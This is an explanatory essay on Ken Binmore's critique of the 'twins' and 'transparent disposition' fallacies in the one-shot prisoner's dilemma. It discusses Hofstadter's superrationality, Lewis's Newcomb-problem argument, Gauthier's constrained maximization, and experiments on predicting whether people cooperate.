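# Binmore's transparent disposition fallacy and twins fallacy about one-shot cooperation

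## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and Binmore's case for defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The standard answer in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is that rational players defect if they meet only once. Many philosophers and social scientists have tried to avoid that conclusion. Ken Binmore, a mathematician turned economist, thinks they have all failed, and he has named two of the mistakes. The *twins fallacy* is the inference that, because two rational players will choose alike, each should choose as if only the matching outcomes were possible. The *transparent disposition fallacy* is the inference that cooperation is rational because others can see a player's disposition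 and will reward a cooperative one.

Binmore held a chair of mathematics at the London School of Economics for many years, and then posts in economics at Michigan, Pennsylvania and University College London, according to Econ Journal Watch's biographical note *Ken Binmore*. He came to the prisoner's dilemma through moral philosophy. His *Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1* (1994), usually called *Playing Fair*, is the first half of a long work on fairness. In his *Review of Game Theory and the Social Contract*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (1995) described the book's task as building the tools for an ethical theory and clearing away earlier failed attempts. Binmore goes through the arguments for cooperating in Chapter 3.

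Binmore has restated these criticisms several times since. His article *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) uses the name "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and refers back to *Playing Fair*. His *Game Theory* (2007), a short introduction for general readers, names both fallacies, calling the other one the "Fallacy of the twins" in the heading and the "twins fallacy" in the text. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the analysis of the game trivial and asks why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious. That chapter opens a collection, *The Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015), in which other writers use other labels. Its index lists neither of Binmore's names for the fallacies, but it has an entry for "symmetry argument" with pages in a chapter by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.

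### The game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version of the traditional story, in which a prosecutor has two suspects who can each confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences for possessing firearms.

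Binmore prefers a plainer story, with players he calls Alice and Bob. Each has access to a pot of money and may either give the other player $2 from it or pocket $1. He labels giving *dove* and taking *hawk*; dove is cooperating and hawk is defecting. If each player also has a dollar to begin with, and cares only about money, the payoffs are these, with Alice's first in each cell:

| | Bob plays dove | Bob plays hawk |
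|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alice plays hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

(Binmore's own table in *Game Theory* leaves out the starting dollar, so his numbers are each one lower. Nothing turns on this, because the zero on a scale of payoffs is as arbitrary as the zero on a thermometer.)

A strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff against every choice the other player can make. If Bob plays dove, Alice gets 4 from hawk and 3 from dove. If Bob plays hawk, she gets 2 from hawk and 1 from dove. Hawk therefore strictly dominates dove for Alice, and since the table is symmetrical, it does for Bob too. Any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

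A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Hawk–hawk is the only one in the table. A player who switches alone from hawk–hawk drops from 2 to 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though each would get one point more if both played dove. From dove–dove, either player can move from 3 to 4 by switching to hawk. In the two mixed cells, the player who chose dove can move from 1 to 2 by switching to hawk.

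To explain why rational players would end up at an equilibrium, Binmore imagines an authoritative book that lists every game and tells rational people how to play it. If the book recommended dove to both players in the prisoner's dilemma, Alice, knowing that Bob had read the same page, would expect him to play dove and would reply with hawk, so the book would no longer be authoritative. He concedes that this defence of equilibrium is circular, since Alice and Bob each play as they do because of what the other does. But he doesn't need it in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can pick the strictly dominant strategy without forming any view about the other player.

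### Playing once and playing again

All of this concerns a *one-shot* game. Cooperation is much easier to explain when the same two people expect to meet again, and Binmore suspects that much of the resistance to his view comes from confusing the two cases.

A player using the strategy game theorists call GRIM plays dove until the other player plays hawk, then plays hawk forever. If Bob plays GRIM, Alice can get 3 in every round by always playing dove. If she plays hawk, she gets 4 in that round and at most 2 in each later round. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that Alice cares about later rounds as much as the current one. Her expected total is then 3/(1 − *p*) if she always plays dove, and at most 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*) if she plays hawk now. Dove is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. The same is true for Bob, so for those values of *p*,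 a pair of GRIM players is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody ever plays hawk.

GRIM is the simplest case of a more general result called the *folk theorem*. If the players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, they can sustain any compromise that gives each of them at least the lowest payoff the other could force on them, which here is 2 a round. Binmore thinks this may be game theory's most significant insight for political philosophy, since it means that people can cooperate without outside enforcement. But they have to notice one another's defections, and he admits that this condition fails in the anonymity of a big city.

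Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which day is the last. If Alice and Bob both know that Saturday is the last day, they play hawk on Saturday. Nothing they do on Friday can then affect Saturday, so they play hawk on Friday too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

Binmore replies that the computer simulations that supposedly show cooperation evolving in the prisoner's dilemma concern the repeated game. The best-known is Robert Axelrod's tournament, in which 63 programs played the game repeatedly against each other and the simple reciprocator TIT-FOR-TAT was the most numerous survivor, though Binmore notes that it made up only a little over a sixth of the final mixture. The philosopher Martin Peterson, editor of the 2015 collection, tries to bring repetition in more subtly. Philippe van Basshuysen's *Book review* (2017) of the collection explains that Peterson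 treats a single player as a bundle of subagents who will probably face each other again in similar games, so that a game that looks one-shot from the outside is part of an indefinitely repeated game among the subagents. If that describes somebody well, Binmore can easily reply that the person was never playing a one-shot game.

### What the payoffs mean

Binmore gives that reply, "then it wasn't the prisoner's dilemma", throughout his treatment of the subject. It rests on a view about what the numbers in the table are, though it can look like a dodge.

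Victorian utilitarians took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Binmore follows the later theory of *revealed preference*, on which payoffs record what a player would choose, so that a higher payoff does not cause the choice. The theory makes no assumptions about what goes on in Alice's head. If her choices are consistent, she behaves as though she were maximizing something, and economists call that something utility. To fill in her side of the table, one therefore has to find out what she would choose in simpler situations where she faces no opponent:

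1. Tell Alice that Bob has already chosen dove, and ask for her move. If she would choose hawk, write a larger number for her under hawk–dove than under dove–dove. Hence the 4 and the 3.
2. Now tell her that Bob has already chosen hawk. If she would again choose hawk, her number for hawk–hawk has to be larger than her number for dove–hawk. Hence the 2 and the 1.
3. She gave the same answer both times, so her choice does not depend on what she knows about Bob's move. If she is consistent, she plays hawk when she knows nothing about it.

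This reading weakens the common objection that decent people, or gangsters with a code of honour, would not betray a partner who had kept faith. Binmore replies that if Alice would choose dove on learning that Bob had chosen it, the payoffs in the table are wrong. Suppose she and Bob each care about the total rather than their own share. The total is 6 for two doves, 5 for a dove and a hawk, and 4 for two hawks. With these totals as the payoffs, dove strictly dominates hawk, and cooperation needs no special theory of rationality. How much people care about each other is an empirical question, which Binmore says game theory does not answer.

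The other objection is that this reduces the case for defection to a tautology. Binmore agrees that it is one but sees no problem with that, because nobody ignores 2 + 2 = 4 for being a tautology.

In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, the philosopher Aki Lehtinen (2011) accepts Binmore's conclusion but rejects his argument for it. Binmore insists that players' payoffs for hawk are higher because they choose hawk. He dismisses as nonsense the claim that they choose hawk because their payoffs for it are higher and they maximize their payoffs. Lehtinen thinks that only the claim Binmore dismisses can be right, because choices in a game cannot define the payoffs of that same game.

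He gives two reasons. Anyone watching the game sees only equilibrium play, in which both players choose hawk, and can't learn from this how Alice ranks the other three cells. Alice also never chooses between outcomes while playing, because she chooses only the row and Bob chooses the column.

Binmore could answer that he takes the payoffs from one-person decision problems, as he says in *Game Theory*, and not from the game itself. Lehtinen anticipates this answer and objects that Alice knows what Bob has done in those problems but not in the game. Using her answers to predict her play therefore swaps one game for another, which is exactly what Binmore forbids his critics to do. Besides, if choices that the players never face are admissible evidence, then so is a choice between hawk–hawk and dove–dove, where Alice would pick dove–dove.

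That last point does not rescue cooperation, since Alice cannot get from one of those cells to the other while Bob's move stays the same. But it does show that Binmore's argument depends on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 set the payoffs, and there are good reasons to set them that way. Step 3 applies the principle of dominance. Under this principle, a player who doesn't know her opponent's move should compare her payoffs within a column, holding that move fixed. Lehtinen calls the argument for playing a strongly dominant strategy compelling and expects anyone who really is in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to defect. He also agrees that if a player cooperates, the table cannot have been a complete description of her motives and constraints. The case for hawk therefore survives his criticism, though it no longer holds simply by definition. Anyone who wants to resist it has to explain why Alice should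 not hold Bob's move fixed.

### What people do in laboratories

Another response to the case for defection appeals to how people behave rather than to what is rational. Real people do often cooperate at first, but Binmore argues that most stop with practice. He reports in *Game Theory* that inexperienced subjects play dove a little more than half the time, and that defection rises steadily until only about 10% still cooperate after ten trials or so. In the 2006 article he bases the claim on two 1995 surveys, by John Ledyard and by David Sally. These cover public goods experiments, which are in effect prisoner's dilemmas for groups, since each member can contribute to a common fund but is better off keeping the money. According to Binmore, both surveys found that 90% of subjects end up contributing nothing. The repetition in such experiments is meant to give subjects practice at a one-shot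 game, with a new opponent each time so that nobody has a reason to fear later punishment.

Binmore explains the early cooperation by habit. Most of the games people play in daily life are repeated, and people have learned social norms that work as equilibria in those games. The wording of an experiment triggers one of these norms, and subjects need a few rounds to discover that it doesn't fit. His favourite evidence comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma of East Africa. Her research assistants immediately recognized it as the "harambee game", after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Her subjects gave generously, even though her game had none of the strict enforcement used in the village collections.

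Binmore interprets an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter similarly. Without punishment, nearly all their subjects were contributing nothing after ten periods. When subjects could pay a small cost to impose a larger one on free riders, they learned to cooperate instead. This result is hard to explain if people only maximize money, because paying to punish a stranger they will never meet again wastes money. Binmore answers that slight anger at free riders would be enough to support cooperation as an equilibrium.

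Other experimenters dispute how slight such feelings are. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Catherine Eckel and Gintis (2009) call Binmore and Avner Shaked's reading of this evidence untenable. This dispute is about what people want, so on Binmore's own principles it cannot settle what is rational in the prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters nearly always pay in money. A subject who gives up a dollar because she would rather not cheat a stranger has different payoffs from the ones in the table, and may be choosing rationally given her own payoffs. The cooperation in the first round is therefore not evidence against Binmore's view, and the defection in the tenth round is only weak evidence for it.

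It is also not obvious that the subjects who switch to hawk have been learning where their advantage lies. Some may have been willing to cooperate with cooperators and given up when they met too few. Binmore quotes an American tax commissioner who said that more people had come to think cheating acceptable because they see others getting away with it and "feel like chumps". This is a complaint about fairness, and subjects who shared it would produce the same decline in cooperation.

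Experiments also give less support to backward induction, or reasoning back from a known last round. Van Basshuysen reports that Charles Holt, Cathleen Johnson and David Schmidtz, in the 2015 collection, had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed and commonly known number of rounds and found more cooperation in the longer games. Strict backward induction predicts no cooperation at any length. Binmore had already allowed for something like this in 2006, citing work by Reinhard Selten and others in which cooperation held up over a finite series and tended to break down only near the end.

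## The argument from likeness and the twins fallacy

One reason Alice might have for not holding Bob's move fixed is that Bob is like her. In steps, the argument is:

1. Alice and Bob are both rational.
2. They face the same problem, since the payoff table is the same from either side.
3. Rational people who face the same problem make the same choice.
4. So the two cells in which they choose differently will not occur, and only dove–dove and hawk–hawk remain.
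5. Alice gets 3 from dove–dove and 2 from hawk–hawk.
6. So Alice should play dove, and by the same reasoning so should Bob.

In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore credits the psychologist Anatol Rapoport with inventing this argument and calls it the Symmetry Fallacy. Rapoport argued that because the players' positions are identical, any choice that is rational for one must be rational for the other. Rapoport also entered TIT-FOR-TAT in Axelrod's tournament, but the symmetry argument doesn't depend on repetition.

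### Superrationality

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) gives a fuller version of the argument in *Metamagical Themas*, having first published it as a magazine column in 1983. He compares the players to two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither influences the other. He argues that if reasoning settles what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, everybody who reasons properly will reach the same answer, so each player need only ask whether it is better for everyone to cooperate or for everyone to defect. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason like this and count on one another to do so.

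He also considers whether such players might do better by randomizing. With Alice and Bob's payoffs, if both play dove with probability *x*, each expects a payoff of 2 + *x*, so the best common rule is to play dove for certain.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends. Each had to give him one letter, C or D, as a move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their game and two defectors $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He told them to consult nobody and to try to make as much money as possible for themselves, without caring whether they beat the others.

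He expected a majority to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Even the cooperators disappointed him, because those whose reasons he reports hadn't used his argument. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who defected, had lost sleep over the problem. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since nothing he did would affect anybody else's choice.

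Scott Buresh came closer to what Hofstadter had in mind. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He worked out that he would make about three times as much by defecting, and defected. So he used his own mind as evidence about the others' choices, but treated those choices as settled when making his own. Hofstadter thinks it was a mistake to treat them as settled, but concedes that people who regard their decision as independent of everyone else's should defect.

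The result is weak evidence about whether superrationality is correct. Hofstadter had told his friends that they were all about equally bright, and he later wished he had added a paragraph stressing that they were all very rational. His argument supports cooperation only among people who can count on each other to accept the argument, and these twenty couldn't. That condition looks hard to meet, since a group of clever people Hofstadter chose himself didn't meet it.

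### The step Binmore rejects

Binmore can agree that Alice and Bob will choose alike, since on his analysis they both play hawk. But in *Game Theory*, he writes that the twins fallacy is to assume that Bob will match Alice whatever she chooses. Bob is rational, so he will not make the irrational choice just because Alice does.

Suppose that reason recommends hawk, so Bob plays hawk. If Alice played dove, she would be making a mistake, and Bob's rationality does not imply that he would make the same mistake at the same moment. She would get 1, not 3. Like Binmore's authoritative book, reason cannot recommend dove, because Alice would reply with hawk.

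On this account, rational players never reach the mixed cells, but Alice still needs to consider them to work out what is rational. Similarly, a competent chess player never gives her queen away for nothing, because she considers what would happen if she did.

Hofstadter's arithmetic example doesn't help his argument. The schoolgirl gets 39 from the numbers, and her calculation doesn't depend on someone else getting the same answer. If a teacher promised both children a prize for writing 49, the answer would still be 39. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Hofstadter relies on both players reaching the same answer to decide what that answer is.

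Hofstadter admits that a player who reasons her way to defection should expect the others to match her just as much as one who reasons her way to cooperation. So he can't get cooperation from agreement alone, and he gets it instead by comparing two uniform outcomes as if Alice could pick one of them. But he also insists that "take your pick" is a misleading way to describe her situation, because she is working out an answer and not freely choosing one. Binmore's diagnosis defeats this version of the argument, because "we will choose alike" doesn't imply "whatever I choose, you will choose too."

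Binmore finds the same error in pundits' arguments for voting. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so pundits tell voters to count the votes of all like-minded people along with their own. A block of 10,000 votes is much more likely to decide the election. Binmore replies that these 10,000 people will not change their decisions about voting if one voter stays at home.

### The appeal to what everybody does

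Binmore opens his 2015 chapter with his mother's question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" As a boy, he would silently answer that he was not everybody. He finds the same reasoning in Spinoza, who held that if reason recommended treachery to a man in danger of death, it would recommend it to all men. He also finds it in Immanuel Kant's *categorical imperative*, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will to be universal laws. *Game Theory* gives a colloquial version, that it is rational to do what you wish everybody would do, and Binmore dismisses this as wishful thinking.

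Unlike the six steps above, the Kantian argument doesn't need a prediction about Bob. A Kantian might play dove while fully expecting him to play hawk, so pointing out that Bob's choice is independent of hers doesn't answer her. Binmore's better objection is that Kant gives no reason to accept the principle as part of rationality. Also, if Alice's conscience favours dove whatever Bob does, her payoffs in the table are wrong, as before.

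Hofstadter's friend Martin Gardner, a writer, was moved by both considerations. He said he would follow the Kantian imperative and choose C if he wanted to maximize his satisfactions, but would choose D if he wanted to maximize his money. He chose D with a sigh.

*Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives* (2006) replies to Binmore by arguing that, if his own theory of how morality evolved is correct, actual moral practice must include norms with the form of categorical imperatives. Binmore could accept this without changing his mind about the one-shot game. A norm can be part of a society's morality, and useful to people who deal with each other repeatedly, without being a principle of rational choice between strangers.

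He does allow that what everybody is doing can sometimes be a good reason to do the same, as in a *stag hunt*, where two hunters can catch a stag if they both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Hofstadter describes a game with the same structure, which he calls Wolf's Dilemma after the mathematician who proposed it. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing.

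Here the best matching outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. If Alice expects the others to hold back, she does best by holding back too. Their likeness to her helps because it gives her some reason to think they have seen this too. But she needs enough confidence in them, and she should press if each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11% chance of pressing. Extra confidence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the surer Alice is that Bob will play dove, the surer she is of getting 4 by playing hawk.

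### When likeness is evidence

A more careful defender of cooperation can drop the claim that Bob is bound to match Alice and say only that her choice is evidence about his. Let *p* be the probability that he matches her, whichever choice she makes. Her expected payoffs are then:

- dove: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- hawk: 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

Dove comes out ahead when *p* is greater than 3/4. If *p* is 0.9, for example, dove gives 2.8 and hawk gives 2.2.

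In this calculation, *p* is the probability that Bob's choice matches Alice's, given what she chooses. If it differs depending on whether she plays dove or hawk, the average of the two values has to exceed 3/4 for dove to be the better choice. When Bob's choice is independent of hers, the two values add up to 1, so their average is always 1/2. The proportion of pairs who choose alike is a different quantity, and it can exceed 3/4 even when Alice has no reason to play dove. In the experiments Binmore cites, about 90% of subjects end up defecting. Two such subjects choosing independently would match 82% of the time, but if Alice played dove, the chance of Bob doing so would still be only 10%.

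Even if the correlation is strong enough, decision theorists disagree about whether it gives Alice a reason to play dove. *Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by the payoff an agent would expect on learning that she had performed them, so under this theory the calculation does give Alice a reason to play dove. *Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they would bring about. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's, so a causal theorist uses a single probability *q* that Bob plays dove, whatever Alice does. Dove then gives 1 + 2*q* and hawk gives 2 + 2*q*, so hawk is better by 1 for every value of *q*.

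The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn turned the evidential calculation into an equilibrium concept. In his *dependency equilibrium*, each player's act has the highest expected payoff given what that act indicates about the other player's act. Dove–dove qualifies if, on the rare occasions when Alice plays hawk, Bob nearly always does too. But hawk–hawk also qualifies, so under Spohn's concept rational players can cooperate but don't have to.

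### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor has predicted that the player will take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to what the player gets, but people who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million.

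David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He first removes what he considers inessential from Newcomb's problem. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the player can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to make one. An obvious one is to put a replica of the player in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica, though usually not a very exact one, is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

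Even a poor replica can make evidential and causal reasoning disagree. Lewis calculates that they disagree whenever the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is only 0.5005. In Alice's table, playing hawk always adds 1 to her payoff and Bob's playing dove always adds 2, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4.

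Emil Badici (2023) calls Lewis's claim the "one-problem thesis" and explains that, if it is true, the problems that support causal decision theory are everywhere, not just in stories about predictors.

Lewis would take the thousand and defect, no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. He reaches the same conclusion as Binmore, but without saying that anyone has analysed the wrong game. Binmore argues that if the players' choices are correlated, they aren't choosing independently and so aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis requires only that neither player's choice causally affects the other's.

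Lewis has the stronger argument, because a payoff table doesn't show how strongly one player's choice indicates the other's. Binmore adds that Alice and Bob would still reject dove if they had correlated information, as in the economist Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, where players act on related signals. In many games, players who follow such signals make correlated choices. If dominance still applies to players with such signals, correlation alone can't show that they are no longer playing the prisoner's dilemma.

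His treatment of Newcomb's problem has a similar weakness. In his version, Bob is the predictor, the first box contains $2 or nothing, and the second contains $1. This gives Alice the payoffs in her table, each reduced by one. Binmore argues that the problem makes three assumptions that cannot all hold: Alice moves after Bob, Bob knows her choice, and she has more than one choice. Taking one box is a dominated strategy if Bob has to act without knowing her choice, but not if he responds to what she does, because she then in effect moves first. Binmore accuses the philosopher Robert Nozick, who made the problem famous, of taking half of his paradox from each game.

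But knowing what somebody will do is different from having seen her do it. A friend can be sure that Alice will accept a free $10 even though she could refuse it. The alleged contradiction also arises only with a perfect predictor, whereas Lewis's version works with one who is barely better than chance. Binmore accepts that an imperfect predictor can satisfy all three assumptions if chance sometimes removes Alice's opportunity to choose differently from Bob. He replies that no adjustment of the numbers could make it optimal to play a strongly dominated strategy. Evidential decision theorists deny this when a player's own choice is evidence about the other's. Binmore may be right, but he needs to argue for causal decision theory rather than just call the other view a fallacy.

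Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, tries to explain why both answers are attractive. Using Lewis's comparison, he recommends taking both boxes if the problem arises once and one box if it is repeated indefinitely. This fits Binmore's suspicion that people's cooperative intuitions come from repeated games. His account may explain well why some people want to take one box, but evidential theorists recommend one box even to someone who will never face another predictor.

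### An exact duplicate

The case for dove looks best when *p* is 1. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines walking up to what appears to be an enormous mirror, reaching out and touching flesh. The universe is symmetrical, and the figure is his double. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird. Leslie doesn't cause the second throw, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. He calls this *quasi-causation* and thinks it is as good as causation for getting things done.

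Leslie then puts a player opposite a computer replica that copies her every movement. She has tested it by waving her arms and biting her tongue. If both press CONFESS, she gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if both press DON'T, she gets a million. Confessing would give her an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica did, but Leslie thinks it would be absurd to confess for that reason.

Leslie compares the replica to an actor who is trying to imitate the player. Dominance reasoning clearly fails with the actor, because her choice largely controls his. Leslie argues that it also fails with the replica, since she can be equally sure of a match, and that this would be true even if the replica failed to match her choice 8% of the time. A causal theorist will accept what he says about the actor but reject the comparison, because only the actor's move is an effect of hers.

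Leslie and Lewis disagree about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Suppose that Alice and an exact duplicate both play dove. On Lewis's reasoning, if Alice had played hawk, the duplicate would still have played dove, so Alice would have got 4 and the two would no longer have acted alike. On Leslie's reasoning, the likeness would have held, so the duplicate would have played hawk too and Alice would have got 2. The table doesn't determine whether Alice should hold fixed the duplicate's move or the likeness. But Lewis's choice is harder to defend here than in the ordinary game, because it requires Alice to reason about a payoff of 4 that she cannot get while the duplicate remains exact.

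The forum essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests another reason people find cooperation intuitive in this case. It is hard to imagine being selfish towards an atom-for-atom copy of yourself, so people may be bringing sympathy into the game. If they are, the payoffs have changed and Binmore's usual reply applies. But the essay doesn't attribute all of the intuition to sympathy, and Leslie's argument works for a player who cares only about her own time in prison.

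Binmore agrees that the twins' reasoning would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which genetically determined behaviour best promotes fitness. But he thinks that game would have only one player, so the argument is "a correct analysis of the wrong game". If exact duplicates also count as one player, Alice is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2, and she should play dove. Lewis would still count two players, since each collects a separate payoff and neither affects what the other does, and he would tell her to play hawk.

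## The argument from visible character and the transparent disposition fallacy

Even if Bob is nothing like Alice, he might be able to tell what sort of person she is. If he plays dove only with people he trusts, Alice benefits from having a trustworthy character, even if she cares only about herself. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

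Gauthier argues first that a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators benefits those who have it, provided others can tell who they are. He then argues that if a disposition is rational, the acts that express it are rational too, even when another act would benefit the person more. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier believes he has justified voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone, that is, from the efficient pursuit of whatever a person happens to want.

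### Two kinds of maximizer

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, so she plays hawk with everyone. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and plays hawk with the rest.

Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that a constrained maximizer compares what she expects from dove with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she would expect from hawk. Suppose Alice is a constrained maximizer and Bob plays dove with probability *s*. She expects 1 + 2*s* from dove and would get 2 if both played hawk, so she plays dove whenever *s* is above one half, although hawk would give her an expected 2 + 2*s*.

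Suppose first that everybody's disposition is completely visible, which Gauthier calls *transparency*. A straightforward maximizer gets 2 from every encounter, because nobody will play dove with her. A constrained maximizer gets 3 when she meets another constrained maximizer and 2 otherwise. If constrained maximizers make up a share *r* of the population, each averages 2 + *r*, so a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward one if there are any other constrained maximizers.

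Mintoff finds a gap even here. If Alice and Bob will each play dove only if they expect the other to, they could both know this and still both play hawk, because neither has a reason to expect dove from the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as somebody who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who looks for some other trait that players could recognize, such as a readiness to repay dove with dove when moving second. Constrained maximizers would then be people who have this trait and play dove with anyone else who has it.

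### How much translucency is enough

Gauthier assumes that people are only *translucent*, not transparent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance, but not with certainty. To work out how much better, we can rescale Alice's payoffs from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one is exploited.

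Everybody gets 1/3 when both players play hawk. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 when she and another constrained maximizer recognize each other, and loses 1/3 when she plays dove with a straightforward maximizer. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

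The first is larger when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or in other words when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* has to be more than three times *q*. If only a tenth are, it has to be more than eleven times *q*. Even when nearly everybody is a constrained maximizer, the ratio has to be above 2, so it isn't enough for people to do slightly better than chance.

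Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, as when Alice recognizes Bob as a constrained maximizer but he fails to recognize her as one. With these payoffs, the condition keeps the same form, but *p* and *q* now stand for the chances that a constrained maximizer will play dove with another constrained maximizer and with a straightforward one, respectively. The form is the same because playing dove always lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3, so each player's mistakes can be counted separately.

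Franssen's other objection is more damaging. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning may work only for a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers who aren't choosing rationally. The calculation above treats *r* as given while Alice chooses her disposition, but if everyone else is choosing too, *r* depends on what they choose. If nobody else is a constrained maximizer, becoming one can only lose Alice money, but if everybody else is, it pays when *p*/*q* is above 2. The choice of dispositions is then a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everybody is constrained and another in which nobody is.

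Mintoff similarly objects that Gauthier treats the other players as responsive when people choose acts but as fixed when they choose dispositions. Gauthier calls the choice among dispositions only a "heuristic device" for asking which disposition maximizes utility. But whether a disposition does so still depends on how many other people have it.

### Can people read each other?

Binmore's factual objection is that people can't reliably read each other's dispositions. In his 2006 article, he treats Gauthier's argument as one of a series of attempts to show that people can signal their strategic dispositions, through involuntary facial expressions or otherwise. He traces the idea back to Charles Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it. His own evidence is that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit. In *Game Theory*, he adds that if people could read each other's commitments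 from their body language, nobody could play poker and actors would be out of work.

This is a good objection to transparency, but Gauthier can accept it and still believe in translucency. Newspapers don't report the ordinary promises people keep, so we can't tell from stories of deceit how often people are deceived. The ratio of *p* to *q* could be 20 even in a world with plenty of con artists. But Gauthier needs a reason to think the ratio is high enough, and it is not obvious that he has one.

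He also has to explain why people don't fake a trustworthy character. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent for this to work. He later dropped that claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely probably outweigh the costs. Parfit asks what those benefits could be, if an insincere promise would work just as well. Peace of mind is one answer, but he doubts it is enough.

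Anyone who might gain from another person's cooperation has a reason to fake a cooperative disposition. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, argue that people have reason both to persuade others that they will cooperate and to see through others' attempts to do the same. If people improve at both, there is no particular reason to expect *p*/*q* to settle above the level Gauthier's argument needs.

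In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank tries to explain why fakes don't take over. He argues that emotions such as guilt commit people to behaviour that would otherwise not be in their interests, and that some outward signs of emotion, such as blushing, are hard to produce or suppress at will. He expects a mixed population of honest people and cheats. When nearly everyone is honest, checking isn't worth the trouble, so cheats prosper. As they become more common, checking becomes worthwhile and their advantage shrinks.

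In a 1993 experiment, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can spot cooperators. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, knowing they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the others. Each subject chose in private and predicted what the other two would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Subjects were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection, although only 26% of choices were defections.

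Later work supports the finding that people can do better than chance. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three similar studies and in 2016 combined the results with all the replications they knew of. They concluded that people can predict a stranger's choice after a brief meeting, even though the stranger has a reason to deceive them.

But the 1993 figures don't meet Gauthier's condition. They imply that subjects expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. If constrained maximizers played dove whenever they expected dove in return, and predicted as accurately as these subjects, *p*/*q* would be about 1.5. With *r* at 0.74, *p*/*q* needs to be nearly 2.4. On the original scale, a constrained maximizer would average about 2.5 and a straightforward maximizer about 2.9.

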